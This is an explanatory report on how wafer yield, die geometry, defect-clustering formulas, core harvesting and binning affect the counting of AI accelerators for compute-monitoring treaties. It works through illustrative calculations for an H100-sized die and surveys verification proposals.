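# How wafer yield, binning and die salvage affect counts of AI chips

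## Why does a count of wafers not give a count of AI chips?

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. They are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon, here 300 mm across, on which a factory (a fab) builds many copies of one circuit. The rectangle that carries one copy is a die. A packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the package goes on sale once it has passed its tests. Fabs report output in wafers, while chip companies report sales in packages. No fixed number converts one into the other, because the conversion depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of those work, what the maker does with the ones that partly work, and how many good dies end up in faulty packages or in storage.

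Few firms make AI chips and their memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, as the maker of almost all advanced logic and the dominant supplier of CoWoS, the process that joins logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Because so few factories are involved, several groups that want an international agreement on AI propose to enforce it partly by monitoring chip production. An inspector would compare the wafers that entered a factory with the accelerators that came out, and would need to know how large a shortfall is normal.

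### From wafer start to shipment

Accelerators in Nvidia's Blackwell generation can have two logic dies. Nvidia designs the chip and orders the wafers from TSMC, which logs each blank wafer as a wafer start when it enters the production line. Over the following months, machines build up layers by repeatedly depositing thin films, printing patterns into them with light and etching the patterns. TSMC holds the wafers throughout this process and still counts them as wafers. Some are lost along the way, because a wafer can break or a machine can run a batch with the wrong settings, and engineers scrap what they cannot rescue. "Wafer output" is therefore ambiguous unless it is defined as either wafers started or wafers finished.

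At wafer test, the next step, fine needles touch the contacts of each die in turn while a tester runs electrical patterns through it. This produces a map of the wafer that marks each die as accepted, rejected, or usable with some faulty blocks switched off. Before this test, an inspector can follow only wafers. The count changes here from wafers to dies, although the dies are still in one piece of silicon. Manufacturers also burn an identifier into each die at this step, according to *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post on chip tracking by nacicankaya.

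Dicing cuts the wafer into separate dies, and a few of them chip or crack. The rest go either directly to packaging or into a die bank, a stock of finished dies held until memory, packaging capacity or a buyer is available.

In the CoWoS process, TSMC attaches the two logic dies and several HBM stacks to an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them, and then mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC also makes interposers in wafer form, and published figures for CoWoS capacity usually count those wafers, so a plant that packages 1,000 "wafers" a month has not used 1,000 logic wafers. Finished assemblies are counted as packages, and the maker can lose both logic dies and all the memory in a package because of one faulty joint.

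The final test runs each package at high temperature and operating speed, then sorts it into a product grade. Packages that pass go to Nvidia's customers, often through a server maker. They are not counted as accelerators until this stage.

Between the wafer count and the chip count, the product can also change owner or custodian. IAPS, a think tank, divides chip-making into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, test and packaging, which a separate company often runs. For example, *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) describes how several organisations handled a chip for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN. GlobalFoundries made the wafers, each expected to yield about 3,500 chips. IMEC, a Belgian research centre, took the order for packaging, and a purpose-built facility tested about 80,000 chips from the volume production. Neither GlobalFoundries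 nor the test facility could have known from its own records both how many wafers went in and how many chips passed.

AI chip makers keep their end-to-end counts private, but physicists have published one for a far simpler chip that read out a particle detector at Fermilab. *The D0 Silicon Microstrip Tracker* (2010) reports 206 wafers with 148 usable die sites each, or 30,488 in total. The project distributed 13,988 chips. On the 155 wafers that went through the test station, digital tests removed 5,347 dies, analogue and miscellaneous tests another 2,892, and a visual inspection after dicing 713 more. Those 8,952 failures explain a little over half of the gap. The other 7,548 sites were on 51 wafers that never went through the test station. Dividing the chips distributed by the sites on all 206 wafers gives a yield of 46%, but the yield on the tested wafers was 61%. These percentages are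 for a small chip from 1997–2000 and do not carry over to a modern AI die, but untested dies can be mistaken for failed ones in any factory's counts.

### The balance

The steps combine into one equation for a given period:

accelerators = (wafer starts × line yield × gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ logic dies per accelerator) − growth in stocks

| Term | Meaning | Kind of number |
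|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | The number of blank wafers that enter the production line. | A count in the foundry's log |
| Line yield | The share of started wafers that survive to the end of production. | Measurement |
| Gross dies per wafer | The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not. | Geometry |
| Die yield | The share of gross dies that the maker accepts at wafer test, including those with some blocks switched off. | Measurement, against a limit that the maker chooses |
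| Packaging yield | The share of assembled packages that pass final test. | Measurement, against a limit that the maker chooses |
| Logic dies per accelerator | The number of logic dies that the design puts in one package. | Design and commercial choice |
| Growth in stocks | The rise in unfinished and unsold items over the period, converted into accelerators. | Commercial choice |

An outsider with a chip can measure the die and work out how many fit on a wafer, but only the factory has measurements of line yield. Die yield and packaging yield also depend partly on which parts the company decides are good enough to sell. If a design has 100 identical blocks and the product needs only 90, a die with one dead block still counts as good. Adding a cheaper model that needs fewer working blocks therefore raises the die yield of the same wafer.

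In an example with invented numbers, a factory starts 1,000 wafers and finishes 950, a line yield of 95%. At 60 gross dies each, the finished wafers carry 57,000 dies, of which the factory accepts 45,600 at a die yield of 80%. Each accelerator uses two dies, so these make 22,800 packages, and 21,660 pass final test at a packaging yield of 95%. Multiplying 1,000 wafers by 60 dies and dividing by two would give 30,000 accelerators, which is 8,340 too many because it ignores yield losses.

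An inspector needs to convert stocks into finished accelerators before subtracting them from expected output. If the die bank grew by 4,000 dies over the period, at two dies per accelerator, expected output falls by 1,900 accelerators rather than 2,000, because one package in twenty would have failed anyway. Wafers still in the line also count as stock. A company that empties its die bank ships more accelerators than its recent wafers could have supplied, so the inspector finds a surplus instead of the expected loss.

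If a package combines different kinds of logic die, each kind needs its own balance, and the scarcest kind limits production. The inspector can also check the count against the supply of HBM, which does not depend on logic yields. To find the most packages the plant can complete in a period, the inspector adds the HBM stacks delivered in that period to any already in stock, then divides by the number of stacks in each accelerator.

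### Four reasons for a mismatch

Suppose the inspector in this example finds 20,000 accelerators where the balance predicts 21,660. Real loss, reclassification, delay and diversion could explain the missing 1,660, alone or in combination.

Real losses leave broken wafers, rejected dies and failed packages, which an inspector can count if the factory keeps them. A die that fails an accelerator's specification may still compute, so rejects that nobody destroys could be a source of unrecorded chips. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021), which covers memory chips, lists defective, out-of-specification and overproduced parts among the chips that untrusted foundries and assembly houses can slip into the supply chain.

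When a die misses the grade for one product, the company may reclassify it and sell it as another. That chip is then missing from an inspector's count of the first product. How much of the gap this explains depends on how an agreement defines an AI chip. A count by model name leaves out every die sold as a cheaper model, while a count by performance threshold leaves out only those that fall below the threshold.

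Production delay creates a temporary gap between wafer and chip counts. Wafers spend months in the line, so the chips shipped this quarter come from wafers started earlier. As long as the business is growing, starts run ahead of shipments, and a naive comparison shows chips missing every quarter. An inspector can check whether delay explains the gap by visiting the physical stock and confirming that the gap for those wafers closes when they come out as chips.

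Inspectors are looking for diversion, in which working wafers, dies or packages leave the declared route. The easiest way to hide it is to make it look innocent. A factory that understates its die yield can write off good dies as rejects, and its books will balance. Wafers can also go unrecorded when they move between buildings that keep separate books. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two fabs of the Chinese foundry SMIC with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them, although regulators treat the buildings as separate. Inspectors who watched only the doors of one building could not account for all the wafers entering and leaving it.

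Even a perfect reconciliation of wafers with finished chips would not detect accelerators that resellers divert after a sale, because those accelerators have already passed final test and been counted in sales figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 accelerators was smuggled to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

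### What the monitoring proposals would count

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted eight proposals for AI agreements by policy. Six include some tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and two include production caps. The count matters most under a cap, because a party could break the cap simply by making undeclared chips.

One of the two capping proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full draft treaty. It would let an executive council limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state could stockpile hardware and then withdraw. Monitoring would run from fabrication through HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, which covers every point in the balance where the unit changes. Other proposals monitor only the fab. *Technical Requirements for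 Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections to check that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) would use such inspections to determine how many chips a fab produces and what kind.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit wrote that it could be "relatively straightforward" to establish world production of cutting-edge chips by monitoring production lines, because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below at the time. That is a good argument for counting wafers, but he adds that processed wafers still have to be diced and packaged. To turn a wafer count into a chip count, an inspector at the fab would also need the wafer-test results and the yields from those later steps.

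Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, come closest to a real reconciliation. Chipmakers would report production volumes and sales to a registry, and inspectors would check the entries against fab output logs, shipping papers and large buyers' purchase records. They also propose production quotas, for which chipmakers would log every wafer batch in a tamper-proof ledger. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), addresses under-reporting with checks that do not rely on the factory's declared output. Inspectors would put instruments on the chip-making machines, track purchases of materials, and continuously monitor what leaves the fab. They would still need yields to convert machine activity or silicon purchases into a number of chips.

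Proposals differ on how exact the count must be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits along the supply chain would probably be enough, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips that diverting them would be noticeable. Scher and colleagues would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That limit is less than 0.1 per cent of the 21,660 accelerators in the example above. Comparing wafers with chips cannot detect a discrepancy that small, so a regime with such a threshold has to rely on other evidence, such as the tracking of individual chips.

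None of these proposals appears to set a tolerance for yield, either as an acceptable percentage gap between wafers and chips or as a rule for setting one. Baker comes closest, saying in a footnote that the margins of error accepted in each part of the verification must be small enough not to add up to too large a margin overall, but he gives no number. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include inventory audits in their fab inspections but leave the details of production tracking to future work. Scher and colleagues leave their monitoring methods to an annex that has yet to be drafted. Their proposed treaty would count defective AI chips as functional until its technical body certifies their destruction. Whether this rule covers a bad die on an uncut wafer depends on the definition of an AI chip, which is also left to the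 annex. Al Ramiah and colleagues list "mismatched inventories" among the violations that could bring sanctions, in the part of their scheme that covers chip-making tools and components. If the same rule applied to wafers and chips without a tolerance for yield, an honest factory would be in breach every month.

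## How many working dies should a wafer give?

Estimating the number of working dies requires knowing how many whole dies fit on the wafer and what share of them have no defects. The die's size gives the first number to within a few dies. The second depends on how many defects the process leaves and how they are spread across the wafer. Engineers have several formulas for this share, which disagree most for large dies, such as those in most AI accelerators.

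The running example is an 814 mm² die, the size of the single logic die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, on a 300 mm wafer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The defect density is a round number for illustration, not a measured figure from TSMC.

### How many dies fit

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². Dividing by 814 gives about 87 dies, but some of those 87 rectangles would hang over the edge of the disc. *IMD1 Integrated Circuit Cost*, a textbook supplement, uses this simple division and warns that it ignores the border. The standard correction is a second term:

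gross dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of the die. The second term divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, which gives roughly the number of dies the edge cuts through. In the example, that is 942 mm divided by 40.3 mm, or about 23, which leaves 63 whole dies. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use the same formula to work out how many chips a given budget will buy.

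The formula still overestimates the number of dies because it treats the wafer as usable right up to its edge. If the outermost 3 mm are unusable, the effective diameter falls to 294 mm and the estimate falls from 63 dies to 60. Manufacturers also need a narrow lane between dies for the saw.

In another respect the formula's count is too low. It ignores where the dies sit, while a factory will look for the best arrangement. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source cost model for chips, therefore counts dies instead of using a formula. It shrinks the circle by the width of the unusable edge, enlarges each die by the width of the saw lane, tries several positions for the grid and keeps the best one.

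Doing the same by hand for the example shows how much position and shape matter. A standard lithography machine exposes a field of at most 33 × 26 mm, or 858 mm², so an 814 mm² die has to be nearly as long and as wide as the field. For a die of 26 × 31.3 mm, with a 3 mm unusable edge and no allowance for saw lanes, 67 whole dies fit if one sits exactly in the middle of the wafer. Shifting the grid sideways by half a die reduces the count to 62. A die of 24.7 × 33 mm has almost the same area, but only 65 fit in the centred position. All these layouts are grids because they assume a blade that cuts straight across the wafer. Plasma dicing etches the dies apart instead, so each row can shift independently, and 71 of the 26 × 31.3 mm dies would fit.

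AnySilicon, a website for chip buyers, advises customers to get the final die count from the foundry, because lane widths, margins and the size of test structures differ between foundries and processes. An outsider's estimate of 63 dies could easily be wrong by four or five. Counting more wafers will not average out this error, because it is the same on every wafer of that product, but an inspector can correct it by examining one finished wafer.

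### If defects fall at random

EESemi's *Test Yield Models*, a reference page for chip engineers, attributes most point defects to dust, particles from the production equipment and flaws in the silicon crystal. At 0.1 defects per cm², a die of 8.14 cm² has 0.814 defects on average, so the wafer's 63 dies have about 51 defects in total.

The simplest model assumes that each defect is equally likely to hit any die, wherever the others have landed. One defect misses a particular die with probability 62/63. All 51 miss it with probability (62/63) multiplied by itself 51 times, which is 44%. For N dies and n defects the expression is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, and when both numbers are large it approaches e^(−n/N). Since n/N is the average number of defects per die, which equals the die's area A times the defect density D, the share of flawless dies is

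yield = e^(−AD)

Engineers call this the Poisson formula, after the probability distribution it is based on. It gives 28 flawless dies out of 63. Of the other 35, about 23 have a single defect, nine have two, and three have three or more. The number of defects per die affects sales because a manufacturer can often switch off one damaged block and still sell the die.

Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, derive the same formula from the failure of individual components. They assume that a chip has n components, that each fails independently with a small probability p, and that one failure ruins the chip. The expected number of failures is np, and the chance of none is e^(−np). They report that in 1964 the engineer B. T. Murphy found that the formula predicted far too low a yield for large chips.

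### Why clustering raises the yield

Defects on real wafers cluster. A scratch runs across neighbouring dies, or a machine sheds a burst of particles over one part of a wafer, and the dies elsewhere stay clean. For a fixed number of defects, clustering leaves more working dies, because more of the defects land on dies that another defect has already ruined.

Suppose half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.2 per square centimetre, so the average is still 0.1. Every die in the clean half works. In the other half, each die has 1.628 defects on average, and 20% of dies have none. The yield over the whole wafer is 60%, compared with 44% when the same defects are spread evenly.

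Murphy's remedy was to treat the defect density as something that varies from place to place, apply the Poisson formula at each density, and average the results. In symbols, with f(D) as the share of the wafer area that has density D:

yield = ∫ e^(−AD) f(D) dD

The well-known formulas differ only in the shape they assume for f(D). In the table, λ is the average number of defects per die, which is 0.814 for the large die and 0.4 for a 400 mm² die.

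| Formula | Assumption about defect density | Yield | 814 mm² | 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | The same everywhere | e^(−λ) | 44% | 67% |
| Murphy | A triangle: most common at the average, thinning out to zero on one side and to twice the average on the other | ((1 − e^(−λ))/λ)² | 47% | 68% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | A gamma distribution, whose spread depends on the clustering parameter α | (1 + λ/α)^(−α) | 51% | 69% |
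| Seeds | An exponential: clean areas are common, very dirty ones rare | 1/(1 + λ) | 55% | 71% |

Murphy's model also has a rectangular version, which assumes that every defect density from zero to twice the average is equally common. It gives a yield of 49% for the large die and, according to EESemi, fits a lot of experimental data.

The negative binomial formula becomes the Seeds formula when α is 1 and approaches the Poisson formula as α grows without limit. In this example, setting α to 5 gives a yield within half a percentage point of Murphy's triangle. This flexibility helps to explain why recent cost models favour it. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), for instance, uses it instead of Poisson because it accounts for defect clustering.

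Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate the process behind it with an urn, an idea borrowed from a 1923 model of epidemics. The urn holds black balls for faulty components and white balls for good ones. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each black ball drawn makes another more likely, so an early run of faults tends to continue. If no balls are added, the draws are independent and the clustering disappears.

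A factory can calculate its own α from the number of defects on each die, data that outsiders don't have. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the number of defects per die equals the mean. Clustering makes the variance larger, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that α is the mean squared divided by the difference between the variance and the mean. If the dies on a set of wafers averaged 0.8 defects with a variance of 1.12, α would be 0.64 divided by 0.32, or 2.

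Without that data, an outsider has to choose α from a wide published range. Bogdanov and colleagues put typical values between roughly 0.3 and 7, which give the 814 mm² die yields of 67% and 46% respectively. They add that clustering effectively vanishes above 4 or 5, although at α = 5 the formula still gives 47%, compared with 44% for Poisson. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon-nanotube transistors, gives 1 to 3 for mature silicon processes, which puts the die's yield between 55% and 49%. Du and colleagues use 1 to 3 for the 65 nm process generation, 4 to 8 for 45 nm and 2 to 5 for 28 nm. All three generations are older than those used for AI accelerators, and the values show no trend that would justify extrapolating to newer ones.

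Another difficulty with using the usual negative binomial formula for AI chips is that it assumes each cluster of defects is larger than a die and has defects spread evenly within it. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a different version for chips of about a square inch, which may be larger than the clusters. The 814 mm² die covers about one and a quarter square inches. That version treats the wafer as a set of independent blocks, and a die that spans several blocks partly averages out their differences. If the example die covered two equal blocks, each with α = 2, its yield would be 48% instead of 51%. This is closer to the Poisson result, so the formula that assumes the most clustering may overstate the yield of very large dies.

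*Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, shows how quickly the formulas' results diverge as chips grow. Its example assumes that each component has a one in ten million chance of failing. For a chip with about a million components, Poisson gives a yield of 90% and the negative binomial gives 92%. For a chip sixteen times as complex, the figures are 19% and 64%. Most factories would see a smaller gap, because the example's settings amount to an α of 0.2, which means more clustering than the 0.3 to 7 range allows. The paper also models clustering by wafer and by batch, since whole wafers and batches can be cleaner or dirtier than others. This affects whether variations in yield average out over a large order.

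### Which defects count

A particle wide enough to bridge two neighbouring wires causes a short circuit if it lands across them, but it may do nothing if it lands on an empty patch of silicon. The critical area is the part of the die where a defect of a given size would cause a fault. It grows with the size of the defect, and it takes up more of the die when the wires are thinner and closer together.

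In practice, engineers heavily simplify the calculation of critical area. Hess and Weiland (1996), in *Issues on the Size and Outline of Killer Defects*, noted that these calculations treat defects as circular discs, while most of the defects they observed had irregular outlines. *YAP+* (2025), a yield model for a technique that bonds dies directly to each other, does better for one type of flaw by computing the critical area separately for each length and orientation of the flaw. Graening and colleagues multiply the die's area by a fixed fraction, which is 0.7 for the 3 nm generation, 0.5 for 40 nm, and somewhere in between for the generations between them. They chose these fractions to make yield vary with the process generation and did not base them on measurements of a particular chip.

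The defect density of 0.1 in the running example includes only defects that damage the circuit, so it already allows for critical area. If it included all particles, and only 70% of the die were vulnerable, the average number of harmful defects would fall from 0.814 to 0.57 and the Poisson yield would rise from 44% to 57%. That is a bigger change than switching from the Poisson formula to the Seeds formula, so anyone who takes a defect density from one source and a formula from another has to check which defects the density includes.

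These formulas leave out losses not caused by particles. EESemi lists uneven layer thickness, misaligned patterns and designs that are too sensitive to normal process variation. Such faults can spoil a whole batch, and they add to the losses in the table.

### What the choice of formula is worth

With the same die and the same defect density, the share of flawless dies ranges from 44% to 55%, or from 28 to 35 dies per wafer. Over 1,000 finished wafers, the difference is about 6,800 dies. Because each H100 has one logic die, that is also a difference of about 6,800 potential accelerators.

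For the 400 mm² die, the gap shrinks to about four percentage points. The edge correction leaves 143 dies on the wafer, of which between 96 and 102 are flawless. Smaller dies waste less silicon because they fit the wafer's curved edge more closely and because each defect ruins a smaller area. The Poisson model gives 28 flawless dies per wafer at 814 mm² and 96 at 400 mm², so the smaller dies provide nearly 70% more flawless silicon by area. A company that builds an accelerator from two 400 mm² dies could get 48 flawless pairs per wafer, before any losses in joining them.

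The 11-point gap is a worst case in that it arises when an outsider uses a defect density without knowing which formula goes with it. An inspector who already has an accurate yield figure for the product doesn't need a formula. If half of the 814 mm² dies are flawless, the Poisson formula fits that yield with 0.085 defects per square centimetre and the Seeds formula with 0.123. The choice of formula matters only when the inspector applies the result to a die of another size. For a 400 mm² die, Poisson now gives 71% and Seeds 67%, which reverses their usual order. According to EESemi, manufacturers compare actual yields at several die sizes with the predictions and adopt the formula that fits best.

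Uncertainty about the defect density can easily affect the result more than the choice of formula. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) assumes 0.13 defects per square centimetre for the early period of the 7 nm generation, a figure it describes as speculation from public data. With α = 2, that gives the 814 mm² die a yield of 43%. Graening and colleagues assume 0.5 for every generation from 3 nm to 40 nm and call it a good density for a mature process. Their critical-area reduction for 7 nm lowers it to 0.32, which gives a yield of 19%. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026), a recent analysis of the H100 itself, uses 0.15 for its worked example, which gives 39%. All three densities are modelling assumptions. Du and colleagues use only 0.03 to 0.05 for the well-established 28 nm generation, and a process's defect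 density can fall a long way as it matures.

Sources use Seeds's name for different formulas. EESemi's page gives it to e^(−√(AD)), but also prints a letter from a reader, Kimo Cummings, who points out that this formula belongs to Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and that Seeds's is 1/(1 + AD). For the example die, Moore's formula gives a yield of 41% and Seeds's gives 55%. Cummings adds that Seeds extended his formula to 1/(1 + AD)^k, where k is the number of critical layers. Feng and Ma give Seeds's model as (1 + AD/c)^(−c), where c is the number of critical levels. Their version divides the total defect density among the levels, while the one Cummings describes only makes sense if D is the density for a single layer. With three layers and the total density of 0.1 in both, Feng and Ma's version gives 49% and the other gives 17%.

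### Why "70% yield" says little by itself

In December 2024, after reports of poor yields on Intel's new 18A process, the company's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger objected that a percentage means nothing without a die size. He recommended defect density as the measure, in a post reproduced in *Former Intel CEO Gelsinger Addresses 18A Chip Yield Controversy*. He is right about the percentage, because the defect density it implies depends on the die size. Under the Poisson formula, a 70% yield on a 105 mm² phone processor implies about 0.34 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only 6% of 814 mm² dies would be flawless. A 70% yield on the 814 mm² die would imply a density of about 0.044, almost eight times lower.

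The yield implied by a defect density also depends on the formula used. In coverage of the same dispute, HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight* reports an estimate that Intel's stated density of 0.4 defects per square centimetre means a yield of 8% for a die that fills the lithography field. That matches Murphy's formula for a die of 858 mm², whereas the Poisson formula would give 3% and the Seeds formula 23%.

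The rule for which dies pass is also missing. Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields* calculates that a defect density of 0.2 would leave 15 perfect dies on a wafer of very large chips, a yield of 24.9%, but explains that Nvidia and Broadcom can sell far more than that because their designs contain spare parts. The H100's design has 144 processing blocks, and Kuruppu and colleagues note that the data-centre version uses only 132 of them. A factory where 44% of dies are flawless could therefore truthfully report a yield of 70% if it salvaged just under half of the flawed ones.

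Imperfect testing also raises the reported figure. In Graening and colleagues' model, if the tests catch 95% of bad dies, 47% of all dies pass although only 44% are flawless. The bad dies that the tests miss later result in faulty packages.

Finally, yield figures differ in which losses they include. WikiChip's *Yield* excludes wafers lost during fabrication, while Feng and Ma's overall yield for a single-die chip includes them, along with losses in packaging and final test. If 70% were an overall yield, and the factory lost 5% of its wafers during fabrication and 5% of its chips in packaging and final test, the die yield would be 78%.

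## How do manufacturers save and sell partly defective dies?

Most of the flawed dies in the running example have only one defect. An AI chip consists largely of copies of the same circuit, so the maker can often switch off the damaged copy and sell the chip with the rest working. Counting only flawless dies therefore greatly understates how many chips a wafer can supply.

### Spare rows, spare cores and fuses

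On-chip memory stores data in a grid of rows and columns, and designers add a few spare rows. When wafer test finds a faulty row, the maker records its address permanently on the die. A small circuit then compares each memory request with that address and redirects requests for the faulty row to a spare. The repaired die has its full memory capacity, so the maker sells it as the same product as a flawless one, and buyers cannot tell the two apart.

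Chips usually store such addresses in fuses, thin strips of conductor whose resistance rises permanently when a strong current passes through them. Each fuse holds one bit, which the chip reads whenever it starts. Fuses can also mark a whole processor core as absent so that the chip gives it no work, a practice engineers call harvesting. A manufacturer can also limit a chip through its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, but this limit may be reversible after the sale, unlike a blown fuse, which is normally permanent.

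A spare core is useful only if the rest of the chip can reach it. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* models each core together with a router, the small circuit that carries data between the core and its neighbours. Routers take up far less area than cores, but a broken router cuts off a working core, so the model gives each core a second connection to the next router in its row. The model also allows for spare dies in a package. According to the paper, too many spares waste area and power.

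### How much of the die goes unused

Nvidia builds its H100 accelerators from a die called GH100, which has 144 processing blocks. The company enables 132 of them in the H100 SXM, a module for dense AI servers, and 114 in the H100 PCIe, a card that fits a standard server slot. Nvidia's technical introduction to the chip (Nvidia, 2022) and its longer architecture paper both give these figures.

Neither product uses all 144 blocks, so even a flawless GH100 die loses at least 12 working blocks when it becomes an H100. Customers who link thousands of accelerators want them to be identical, and the maker can promise only what nearly every accepted die can deliver. Both products also use only 10 of the design's 12 memory controllers and 50 MB of the 60 MB in its largest on-chip cache.

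AMD publishes similar figures for its MI350 series, launched in 2025. Each accelerator has eight compute dies, and AMD builds 36 compute units into each die but activates only 32, citing yield and operating frequency. In the Chips and Cheese interview *AMD's Freshly-baked MI350* (2025), Alan Smith, AMD's chief architect for these products, explains that the four extra units, one in each of the die's four groups, are for harvesting. He says AMD also chose 32 because it is a power of two, as are the dimensions of many matrices in AI work, so the chip can divide the work evenly.

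| Accelerator | Compute dies | Blocks built per die | Blocks enabled per die | Share enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1 | 144 | 132 | 92% |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 1 | 144 | 114 | 79% |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 80 | 74 | 93% |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 36 | 32 | 89% |

The B200 row comes from Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement*. The MI300X row comes from AMD's description of the previous generation, in which it disabled two units per die to manage yield. Nvidia's and AMD's blocks differ in size and speed, so the numbers are comparable only as shares.

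The share of units enabled on a die is a poor guide to how many defects a process leaves. AMD went from disabling two units in 40 to disabling four in 36, partly because it preferred the number of active units to be a power of two, in this case 32. Smith adds that the older die needed more active units because one product, the MI300A, has only six compute dies and still had to reach a performance target for supercomputers.

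Product specifications usually omit the disabled blocks. The MI355X has 288 compute units in its silicon, but AMD's product page lists 256. For the MI455X, its 2026 successor, AMD advertises 256 active processors, 32 on each of eight dies. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many spare processors the dies contain.

### From 44% to 72%

We can estimate the effect of harvesting on the example by assuming that identical cores fill 60% of the 814 mm² die and that any defect in the remaining 40% ruins the die. The 60% is an illustrative round number, not a figure from Nvidia. The average die's 0.814 defects would then be split into 0.488 in the cores and 0.326 elsewhere.

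The share of dies with no defect outside the cores is e^(−0.326), or 72%. Almost all of these also have enough working cores, as the next calculation shows. Harvesting therefore makes half of the flawed dies saleable and raises the accepted share from 44% to 72%, or from 28 dies per wafer to about 45. Of the 45, 28 are flawless, between 13 and 14 have one defect in the cores, and about four have two or more.

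The spares take up space that could have held other dies. If cores fill 60% of the die, 12 spare cores out of 144 occupy 5% of it, about 41 mm². Without them the die would measure 773 mm², and 67 would fit on a wafer instead of 63. But every core would then have to work, and only 46% of the dies, or about 31, could be sold. In this example, including the spares gives the maker 14 more dies to sell per wafer.

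Harvesting also makes the choice of yield formula less important, because only 40% of the die is still vulnerable to defects. The die therefore yields like one of 326 mm². The Poisson and Seeds formulas, which were 11 percentage points apart for flawless dies, give 72% and 75% with harvesting. Over 1,000 wafers, the difference shrinks from about 6,800 dies to about 2,000.

The new uncertainty is the share of the die's area in which a defect is fatal. The assumed 40% is probably too high for the GH100, because spare rows can repair many defects in its cache and the H100 can do without two of its memory controllers. If the share were only 20%, 85% of dies would pass, which is eight more per wafer. An outsider who knew the defect density exactly but had the wrong share could still be off by 8,000 dies in 1,000 wafers. The designer knows the correct share, which should be the same for every wafer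 of that design.

### Why defects alone do not explain the lower grade

Random defects make too few dies unfit for the SXM module to supply the PCIe card, which has 114 blocks. A die misses the SXM specification only if more than 12 of its 144 blocks fail. If each defect disables one block, that takes at least 13 defects in the cores, where the average is about half a defect per die. By the Poisson formula, the chance is about one in a hundred trillion.

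That calculation overstates how many defects a die can tolerate, because the blocks come in pairs. The design has 72 pairs, and the H100 SXM uses 66. If one defect disables a whole pair, seven defects in different pairs rule a die out. The chance of this is still less than one in a million, so in this example Nvidia would have to process around 25,000 wafers to find one such die among those with no fatal defect. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, five times the assumed density, about 1.3% of the otherwise usable dies would have seven or more defects in the cores.

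Clustered defects raise these odds, but not by enough if the clusters are larger than a die. For the same example, the Seeds formula gives about one die in 10,000. A scratch or a burst of particles within one die could disable many blocks at once, but it would often also ruin the die by hitting the 40% of its area that has no spares.

The layout of the die better explains some of the lower grade. Nvidia arranges the 72 pairs of blocks in eight clusters of nine, and a single defect in the circuitry that a cluster's blocks share could disable all 18 of them. Nvidia specifies eight working clusters for the H100 SXM and "7 or 8" for the PCIe card, so a die that has lost one cluster can still be used in a PCIe card. If this shared circuitry took up 4% of the die (an invented figure), about 1,500 dies in a batch of 1,000 wafers would lose exactly one cluster and have no fatal defect elsewhere,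 or about 3% of all saleable dies.

AMD's layout creates a similar limit. If each group of nine compute units needs eight working ones, a die with two faulty units in the same group fails, even though the other three groups each have a spare. Two randomly placed faulty units fall in the same group 23% of the time.

If PCIe cards make up much more than a few per cent of sales, most of them contain dies with enough working blocks for an SXM module. Those dies may have been too slow or used too much power. Nvidia may also have used them just to fill orders for PCIe cards, which it recommends for mainstream servers in standard racks. Makers of graphics chips can often sell reduced dies to gamers, but Nvidia has few other ways to sell weak GH100 dies because only two of the block pairs in an H100 can process graphics.

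### Sorting by speed and power

Two defect-free dies can still perform differently. Small variations in transistor width or layer thickness make some dies faster than others. A slow die needs a higher voltage to reach the same speed, and power use rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so 5% more voltage raises power use by about 10%. Dies with very fast transistors tend to leak current even when idle. After testing, the manufacturer sorts the dies into grades by speed and power use, which is known as binning.

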